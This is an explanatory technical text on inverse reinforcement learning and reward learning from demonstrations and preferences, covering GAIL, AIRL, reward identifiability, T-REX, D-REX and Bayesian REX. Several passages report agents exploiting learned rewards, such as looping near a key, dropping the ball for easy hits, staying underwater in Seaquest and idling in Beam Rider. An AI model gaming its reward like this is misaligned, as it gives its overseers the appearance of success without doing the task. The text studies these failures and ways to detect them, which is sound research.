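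### Testing without a ground-truth reward

In most of the experiments so far, researchers hid a known reward from the learner and used it to evaluate the result. The reward function of a Pittsburgh taxi driver is unknown, so Ziebart and colleagues used held-out routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* acknowledges that the quality of a route recommendation is hard to assess and evaluates route prediction instead.

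Held-out routes are a fair test of whether a model predicts what drivers do. They cannot measure regret, because that would require knowing how much a driver loses by taking the wrong road. They also cannot distinguish two rewards that predict the same routes in the test data, such as those of the interstate lover and the turn hater on the way to the hotel. A model probably cannot score 100%, because route choices vary between drivers and with conditions. In a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city, at most eight agreed on the best route between one familiar pair of places, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

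A learned reward also depends on the assumed link between reward and behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the link between people's preferences and their behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. If a driver avoids a shortcut because he has never heard of it, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning will fit a reward that penalises something about that road. This reward may still predict the same driver's routes correctly, but a navigation device that used it would steer other people away from the shortcut too.

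### Keeping several rewards in play

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one. The probabilities before the learner sees any data are called the prior. Each demonstrated action then raises the probability of rewards that make the action likely and lowers that of the others. Suppose the learner considers only the interstate lover and the turn hater, and gives each a probability of 50%. The hotel trips leave these at 50%, because both rewards explain them equally well. If the driver then faces the later choice and takes the route with two interstate miles and two turns, the probability of the interstate lover rises to 84%. Maximum entropy IRL would have produced one set of weights after the hotel trips, without showing that the alternatives fitted just as well. However, the answer from Bayesian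 IRL depends on the prior, and the learner has to work out the best behaviour for many candidate rewards instead of one.

### What kept these methods small

Ziebart and colleagues believed theirs was the largest IRL problem anyone had attempted, by amount of demonstration data. But road maps suit the method unusually well, because the researchers knew where every turn led, the number of segments was finite, and they could name the features that drivers were likely to care about. They still had to restrict the set of routes to speed up training.

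A robot has few of these advantages. If it has ten joints and each can be in ten positions, there are ten billion states even without counting joint speeds, which is too many to compute a table of Z(s) at every update. The programmer usually doesn't know the exact probabilities of the next state either, so solving the forward problem takes a full reinforcement learning run with an algorithm like PPO. Abbeel and Ng needed 30 rounds of planning for each driving style, in a simplified version of a simulator with five actions. A method that adjusts the weights hundreds of times would need hundreds of reinforcement learning runs.

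The features are the other obstacle. Abbeel and Ng noted that a separate feature for every state and action could represent any reward, but such a reward would not generalize to states missing from the demonstrations. With fewer features, someone has to choose them, and a reward built from road types and turns cannot represent a driver's dislike of steep hills. Nobody knows how to choose the right features by hand for a robot that sees through a camera, so later versions use neural networks to learn the reward directly from states and actions.

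## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that transfer

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains two neural networks against each other and avoids the repeated planning and hand-chosen features of maximum entropy IRL. One network is the policy, and the other is a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. The policy earns more reward for steps that the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. GAIL takes this design from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

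### Imitating without a reward function

Maximum entropy IRL makes a policy's feature totals match the expert's. If each state-action pair is its own feature, the policy must take each action in each state as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon proved that reinforcement learning produces exactly this match when it optimises a reward that IRL inferred without restrictions. Anyone who only wants a policy can therefore match these frequencies directly, without inferring a reward.

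An exact match is useless with few demonstrations, because the expert never visited most of a robot's possible states. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar steps, so it can judge steps that no demonstration contains. Let D be the probability that a step came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, and costs instead of rewards, but the method is the same.) Training the classifier maximises

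average of log D over the expert's steps + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's steps

and the policy's reward for a step is −log(1 − D). With unlimited data, the best classifier outputs the step's frequency in the expert's data divided by the sum of its frequencies in both sets.

Suppose the expert in the corridor from section 1 steps right 90% of the time, and the policy still moves at random. Ignoring discounting, this gives:

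| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of policy's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 47% | 33% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Left from cell 1 | 5% | 33% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Right from cell 2 | 43% | 17% | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Left from cell 2 | 5% | 17% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Stepping right gives a higher reward in both cells, so the policy moves towards the expert's behaviour. Each round of GAIL collects rollouts, then takes one gradient step on the classifier and one TRPO step on the policy. A single policy update replaces the complete planning problem in the inner loop.

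Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with known cost functions. They used these functions to train the experts and score the results, but hid them from the imitators. On most of the robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0%. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, it matched the expert for every number of demonstrations tested.

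Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, never passed 60% on Humanoid. Its small mistakes lead it to states the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes bigger ones. But it needs no practice in the environment, and on Reacher it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL used about as much simulated practice as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost.

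### Why the finished classifier is not a reward

As the policy improves, the two columns of frequencies in the table converge. When they are equal, D is 0.5 for all four steps and every reward is 0.69. A new policy trained on this frozen classifier would get the same reward for stepping left as for stepping right. Because the reward is positive, the new policy would earn the most reward by never ending the episode, a bias discussed in section 9.

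A real classifier never becomes perfect, so its outputs will vary a little. But this variation reflects the remaining differences between the expert and the last policy, and carries little information about the task. GAIL's classifier is useful during training because it keeps changing with the policy, but that also makes it a poor record of what the expert wanted.

### A classifier with a reward inside it

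Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a reward survives training. Their method is called AIRL. If the expert and the policy visit the states equally often, the best classifier's output depends only on how likely each of them is to take the action:

D = π_E(a|s) / (π_E(a|s) + π(a|s))

The program already knows the policy's probability π(a|s), so the network only has to learn the expert's. AIRL replaces the expert's probability with exp(f), where f is the network's output:

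D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D and 1 − D have the same denominator, it cancels, leaving

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

In the corridor, f should settle at log 0.9 = −0.11 for stepping right and log 0.1 = −2.30 for stepping left. While the policy still chooses at random, the rewards are −0.11 + 0.69 = 0.59 for right and −2.30 + 0.69 = −1.61 for left. Once the policy also steps right 90% of the time, D is 0.5 and both rewards are 0, as uninformative as GAIL's, but f is still −0.11 for right and −2.30 for left.

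The term −log π(a|s) is the entropy bonus from section 4, so the policy maximises f plus entropy. This is the objective of maximum entropy IRL with f as the reward. Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed this form of classifier for whole rollouts in 2016. Fu and colleagues applied it to single steps because estimates from whole rollouts were too noisy for the policy to learn well.

### When the controls are reversed

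This f is still a poor reward in a new environment. If we freeze it and train a new policy π there on f − log π, the reward for each step is log(π_E/π). Its average is at most zero, and reaches zero only if the policy copies the expert's action probabilities. So the best policy acts as the expert did, even if the same actions now have different effects.

If an engineer reverses the corridor's controls, the agent will press "right" 90% of the time and keep hitting the wall. It will take 110 steps on average to reach cell 3, while the expert needed 2.3.

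Potential shaping can stop a learned reward from transferring to an environment with different dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states. For the expert that maximum entropy IRL assumes, log π_E equals the advantage, which is the true reward shaped by the value of each state. This shaping does not change the optimal policy if it is computed from the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward network that receives only the state and the action learns where each action led during training, so its shaping is wrong when the dynamics change.

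Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h is a potential. If the true reward r also depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. The classifier can then fit the expert by making g equal to r and h equal to V, each up to a constant. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

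The full loop looks like this:

1. Run the current policy and collect its rollouts. Fu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps per round on most robot tasks.
2. Train g and h so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward f − log π(a|s).
4. Update the policy on these rewards with a policy-gradient method, then return to step 1. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, but PPO can replace it.

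Step 2 trains the classifier to correct the current policy, so the classifier can stop penalising mistakes that only earlier policies made. Fu and colleagues note that this makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch, since a new policy starts out making those mistakes. They reduced the problem by including rollouts from the previous 20 rounds in the classifier's training data, though AIRL's reward still failed when retrained in the maze of section 8.

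### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Like Ho and Ermon, Fu and colleagues trained the experts for the robot tasks on a hidden ground-truth reward and used the same reward to score the results. To test transfer, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in a modified environment. For comparison, they also trained a policy in the modified environment directly on the ground-truth reward.

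The first experiments used random environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 in a single state. When the reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on the learned reward was optimal after the transitions changed. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than random.

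In the next test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. Policies trained on rewards from Finn's whole-rollout method scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −29.9.

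The hardest test changed the robot's body. A four-legged "ant" demonstrated running, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The average scores over five runs were:

| Method | Disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Trained on the ground truth | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole-rollout method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Whole-rollout method, state-action reward | −44.8 |
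| GAIL's policy, transferred | −58.8 |

The policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the ant to face forwards and made it crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. This is good evidence that the reward described the goal of moving forwards rather than the original gait. But the policy got less than half the possible score, so the reward, or the training on it, was far from perfect.

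### Imitation from 50 demonstrations

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods without changing the environment, using 50 demonstrations per task:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
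| Whole-rollout method | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

GAIL and AIRL with a state-action reward performed about equally well, and each did better on two tasks. Learning an explicit reward therefore had little downside, contrary to Ho and Ermon's argument that it is slow and indirect. It also didn't help here, because copying the expert is enough when the environment stays the same.

Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward halved its score on HalfCheetah, probably because HalfCheetah's true reward includes a penalty for forceful actions, which a function of the state alone cannot express directly. So the version of AIRL that transfers best can be worse at imitation.

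### What one expert can reveal

Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and training reaches the optimal f. The environment must also satisfy a "decomposability" condition, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

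The condition fails on a ring of four numbered cells if the agent must move one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. Odd cells are then linked only to odd cells, and even cells only to even ones. The agent alternates between odd and even cells whatever it does, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether odd cells carry a bonus. If the agent may also stand still, all the cells are linked, and an expert who liked odd cells would wait on one.

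*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that some environments satisfy this condition but still leave the reward ambiguous. This can happen when outcomes are random. For example, suppose every action leads to the same probability distribution over all the states. The states are all linked, but the expert can't influence which one it reaches, so we can't infer from its choices which states it prefers.

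*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that covers random outcomes, and credits it to Cao and colleagues. Each action a has a matrix T_a of the probabilities of moving between states. The test subtracts each of the other matrices from the first and stacks the differences. One expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The actions must therefore differ enough in which states they lead to. For the ring, the stack has rank 2 instead of the required 3, and for the lottery it has rank 0.

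In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report that later users of AIRL have had trouble with transfer. They attribute this mostly to the policy learner and propose a weaker condition that large environments nearly always meet. For γ close to 1, the condition requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of the expert's probabilities of moving between states. The ring seems to be a counterexample, because it meets this condition but no demonstration there can reveal a bonus on odd cells.

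Their practical advice does not depend on this condition. They recommend PPO while AIRL is learning the reward and SAC in the new environment, and report much better transfer with this combination. This makes sense given the two algorithms' strengths (see section 4), but a better policy learner cannot make up for information missing from the demonstrations.

### Experts in different environments

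A state-only reward cannot describe every task. If the reward may also depend on the action, demonstrations from one expert cannot determine it uniquely, because any choice of potential gives another reward that fits them. A second expert with the same goal but different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity (section 5).

Suppose one expert uses the corridor's normal controls and another uses the reversed ones. A reward for pressing "right" explains the first expert's behavior but not that of the second, who mostly presses "left". A reward for being in cell 3 explains both. If the episode continues after the goal, the two experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant.

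Rolland and colleagues found a general test for whether two experts determine the reward up to a constant. A reward that fits both experts must equal λ log π¹(a|s) plus a shaping term with potentials v¹, and also λ log π²(a|s) plus a shaping term with potentials v², where π¹ and π² are the experts' policies and λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknown potentials in total. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the behaviour, so the equations always leave at least one degree of freedom. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if there are no other degrees of freedom, which means that the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

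All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states reached the required rank of 35. A 10 × 10 grid also met the rank condition when the experts faced different amounts of random movement, or the same amount with different discount factors.

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts demonstrate the task. If the state includes something no action affects, such as the wind, the experts' behaviour can't reveal a bonus for windy days. This ambiguity is often harmless, because the next agent can't change the wind either. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward, but demonstrations under four wind distributions were enough to train an optimal policy under other wind distributions.

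### Finite demonstrations

The rank test assumes that the learner knows the experts' exact action probabilities, but in practice the learner has to estimate them from demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that small errors in these estimates can produce a reward that works very badly in a new environment.

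Their example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action taken in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the second expert avoids that action only slightly more often than chance. A learner with limited data could easily accept the opposite reward, a penalty for state 1, since both experts are almost optimal under it too. In a third environment where actions control the next state, a policy trained on that reward would favour state 0.

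Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle. In the simplest case, we can draw the rewards that fit each of two experts as a line, and the true reward is where the lines cross. A small error in either line moves the crossing only a little if the angle is wide, but can move it a long way if the lines are nearly parallel. The upper bound on the transfer error is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle, so reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 91 times larger.

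They tested this on a grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds gave wider angles, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. The tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than a person would provide. A reward learned from a single expert also has a transfer guarantee, but only for environments similar to the expert's own.

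### Choosing where the expert should act

If demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to change, the learner can choose the environment in which to request the next demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour should depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the guaranteed upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, no matter how many environments are available.

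In one experiment, they learned from 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states, then tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The training environments either all differed from each other by about the same amount or were a mixture of similar and unusual ones. The table shows the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
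| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

GAIL did worst even though it used a newly optimised policy in each test environment, which is consistent with its classifier being a poor reward. IRL in a single environment also did worse than behavioural cloning, so a learned reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy. Most of the improvement came from using expert demonstrations from several environments. Choosing those environments actively made a large difference only in the mixture, where some were redundant.

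In a set of 100 mazes, actively choosing the maze for each demonstration did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The active method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues got their best results by skipping the initial cycling that their guarantee requires, so the theory is stricter than these tasks require. Their experiments used small environments where they could compute the best policy exactly, and simulated experts who followed the assumed model. The ant experiment had none of these advantages, and there is no comparable guarantee for neural-network rewards learned from robots or people.

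## Demonstrations combined with preferences in Atari games

A policy that imitates an expert rarely does much better than the expert. Learning from preferences doesn't have this limit, but people can only prefer good behaviour once the agent has produced some, which may take a very long time in a hard game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined the two methods. They used demonstrations to get the agent to the interesting parts of a game, and comparisons to improve what it did there.

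### Starting from an expert's games

An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game. Training then had four steps:

1. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and collect comparisons of 500 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. Fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss from section 3, then train the policy on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards attached.
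4. Train the policy in the game for 100,000 steps with the reward model fixed, collect comparisons of new clips and update the reward model. Repeat this step 500 times.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, and shorter ones used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

The policy learner was DQfD, a version of deep Q-learning (DQN) that uses demonstrations. Like SAC, DQN trains a network Q(s, a) on stored steps, but the agent takes the action with the highest Q, apart from an occasional random one. DQfD keeps the demonstrations in the buffer permanently and adds a loss that pushes Q for the expert's action above Q for every other action until the gap is at least 1. The reward model computes each stored step's reward whenever the learner draws that step, so the buffer never holds outdated rewards.

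Some runs also used automatic labels. The software paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random demonstration clip and labeled the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without any human work. GAIL's classifier also learns to score the expert's steps above the policy's, but here later comparisons between the agent's own clips can still help the policy outperform the expert.

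### Nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require a lot of exploration before the player scores. A script that used the hidden game score answered most of the comparisons.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Private Eye was the clearest exception, because comparisons made the policy worse there unless the automatic labels were included. Ibarz and colleagues also compared their scores, from the full schedule with automatic labels, with those of DQfD trained on the true reward:

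| Game | Best demonstration | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
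| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. In most of the other games, the trained policy stayed far below the expert, so when it beat imitation learning, it was often beating a weak policy. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to resurface. The experimenters had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by staying underwater and shooting enemies.

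Demonstrations helped most in the three exploration games and Q\*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, brought a clear improvement, and demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert drove badly and the imitation loss kept pulling the agent back towards that driving. The automatic labels had a similar drawback in Breakout, where the expert never tunnelled through the wall, as good players do, to make the ball bounce behind it.

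The choice of policy learner also made a large difference. On Enduro, DQN without demonstrations scored 1,600, while the 2017 policy-gradient learner had scored 0 with synthetic labels. On Beamrider, the policy-gradient learner did better, scoring 10,000 to DQN's 3,000.

### Learned reward against true reward

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward, both summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, to check whether a bad score came from the reward model or the policy learner. If the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and a constant, the points lie on a straight line.

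In most games, the reward learned from synthetic labels was fairly close to a linear function of the game score, especially over 1,000 steps. With human labels, the Q\*bert model did not capture small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had coloured one tile or two, but this mattered little over 1,000. The reward learned from human labels did not align with the score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which did not lower the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

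The plots also show a weakness of comparisons. Clips worth 11 and 100 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the model needs pairs that link the two through clips with rewards in between.

The reward model's training loss was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its lower bound, the highest ratio of any game, because cars earn points continuously and the script preferred one clip even when the two differed by only one point. The model did not capture these small differences but learned about larger events such as crashes, and the agent drove well.

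Ibarz and colleagues then made the script give wrong answers at a range of rates. The human annotators had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at this rate did little damage in most games, but Montezuma's Revenge was much more sensitive to them. Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result with human annotators in that game, and the penalty for dying explains another part.

### Freezing the reward

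In a further test, they froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward model, although a finished reward model might seem easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their learned return kept rising while the true score collapsed.

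The plots suggest that this can happen when a reward model gives the right total over 1,000 steps of normal play but gets the timing wrong. For example, if it gives the reward for a key just before the player touches it, an agent can step back and forth next to the key and collect the reward repeatedly. While comparisons continue, the annotator sees clips of this behaviour and can mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards, though scores also dropped temporarily during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels.

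### Ranking poor demonstrations

A person had to keep making all these comparisons during training. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collected all their human input before training. Their method, T-REX, starts with a few demonstrations of varying quality, ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model to the ranking, again with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then trains a policy on the fixed reward with PPO.

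Twelve ranked demonstrations give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network that takes images as input. T-REX therefore trains on thousands of pairs of short segments cut from the demonstrations, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good player sometimes plays badly. For most games, the segment from the better demonstration had to start at least as late as the other, so that the late part of a worse demonstration was never compared with the opening of a better one.

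The learned reward can lead to a policy better than any demonstration. Suppose a robot makes three runs of ten steps each, at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and a person ranks the faster runs higher. A reward of 0.1 × speed per step gives the runs totals of 1, 2 and 3, which matches the ranking. A run at speed 6 would get a total of 6, so PPO will make the robot run as fast as it can. A method that matches the average behaviour in the demonstrations would make it run at a speed of about 2.

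But a reward of −0.1 × |speed − 3| gives the runs totals of −2, −1 and 0. The gaps between the runs are the same, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same, but the best speed under this reward is 3. We cannot tell from the ranking which reward is right. Extrapolation works if the network happens to continue the trend as the person intended. It can also fail because the network learns to reward something that merely correlates with a high rank (section 9).

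### Scores beyond the best demonstration

For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues trained PPO policies on the true reward, saved them at early stages of training, and recorded 12 episodes of their play. In one set of runs, they ranked the episodes by true score. In another, crowd workers compared videos of the episodes in pairs, and the majority of six answers decided each comparison.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human labels correct |
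|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with true rankings and in five with human rankings. GAIL scored below 1 on Breakout and Enduro when trained on demonstrations as good as T-REX's best. However, each T-REX score is the best of three runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the hidden reward.

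T-REX's demonstrations were also very weak. Ibarz and colleagues' expert scored up to 19,844 on Beamrider, about 15 times the score of T-REX's best demonstration. T-REX still outscored their method on three of the seven games that both papers tested (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest), with 66 comparisons instead of thousands.

A high score does not always mean that the learned reward is good. Brown and colleagues plotted predicted returns against true returns for rollouts much better than the demonstrations, and found accurate extrapolation in five games, which did not include Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, PPO found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid. No demonstration contained this behaviour, but it happened to score many points. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games, so the policy neither won nor lost by much.

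T-REX also gave mixed results on simulated robots. In the worst set of demonstrations for the two-legged HalfCheetah, the best run covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX raised this to 46.9, mainly by crawling faster in the same style, while PPO trained on the true reward reached 199.1. The four-legged Ant covered 54.6 in its best demonstration but only 7.3 after T-REX, and its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely.

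Human demonstrations worked in some cases. Given 12 playthroughs by novices and their true ranking, T-REX scored about 20,000 on Video Pinball, where the best novice scored 4,210. However, it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, the game T-REX failed earlier, Montezuma's Revenge involves finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

### Rankings made by adding noise

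*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need to supply a ranking. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone with increasing noise, for instance by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. It ranks every rollout with less noise above every rollout with more and passes the ranking to T-REX.

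Suppose a cloned driver leaves the road 2% of the time, and this rises to 10% and then 40% as the noise increases. The reward model learns to penalise leaving the road. If the radio is on half the time at every noise level, it doesn't help predict the ranking, so the learned reward needn't depend on it. However, a pointless habit of the demonstrator, such as always driving in the left lane, also fades as the noise increases, so D-REX may reward it.

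The paper gives a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, it is enough that

best return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the reward of any state and d measures how far the new policy's feature totals are from the best policy's. In the corridor from section 1, the best return is 9 and a demonstrator who turns back once gets 7.29, a gap of 1.71. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the last term is 2, so there is no guarantee. Errors of up to 0.05 reduce it to 1, which leaves 0.71 for d. With γ = 0.99 the same errors would count ten times as much, so the condition is hard to meet in long tasks. A worse demonstrator makes it easier to meet, simply because there is more room for improvement.

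Rankings can also reduce the ambiguity described in section 5. For example, they rule out a reward of zero everywhere, under which no demonstration would be better than another. Brown and colleagues prove that if each comparison ruled out a random half of the possible weights, seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. Comparisons between noise levels are far from random, so this is a best case.

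D-REX depends on performance getting steadily worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex tasks. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training a policy on a fixed reward, because the policy may reach states that no demonstration contains.

### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

T-REX returns a single reward function, even when others fit the ranking equally well. Bayesian IRL would keep them all (section 5), but it has to compute the best behaviour for each one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) avoids this with Bayesian REX, which checks a candidate reward function against the ranking by adding up its rewards over each demonstration, without planning.

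They also made candidate rewards very quick to test by training a network to turn each screen into 64 features, freezing it, and varying only the weights on those features. Each demonstration's feature totals stay fixed, so testing a new reward takes a few multiplications. On a laptop, they generated 100,000 candidates from 66 comparisons in about five minutes, whereas one candidate in ordinary Bayesian IRL would take over ten hours of PPO training.

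Policies trained on the average of these rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, and beat T-REX in three. The spread of the candidates can also expose a policy that exploits the learned reward. In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. Its true score is 0, but its average learned return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. Brown and colleagues found that the 5th percentile of the candidates' predictions, a pessimistic estimate of the return, was 31.5 for the best player and −1,557.1 for the agent that did nothing.

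This check measures how much the candidates' estimates differ, and they can differ for good behaviour too. In Breakout, a policy that actually scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370.2, far below the 1.0 of a policy that never released the ball. No demonstration scored above 32, so the demonstrations contained little information about the upper rows of bricks. Adding one rollout from each policy to the ranking raised the good policy's 5th percentile to 289.1 and lowered the idle one's to −13.5. It is therefore better to ask a person about a policy with a low estimate than to reject it on that estimate alone.

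### Using preferences to choose what to imitate

*Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) relies much less on extrapolation. Its method, PAIL, also learns a reward from comparisons, but uses it only to decide which rollouts to imitate. Each demonstration gets a weight proportional to exp(R/β), where R is its learned return and β controls how selective the imitation is. With returns of 10, 20 and 30 and β = 7, the weights are about 4%, 18% and 77%. PAIL then imitates the weighted demonstrations with an adversarial method similar to GAIL, using SAC to train the policy.

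As the policy improves, PAIL adds the most promising recent rollouts to the set and collects new human comparisons to judge the new behaviour. The policy can therefore gradually outperform the original demonstrations.

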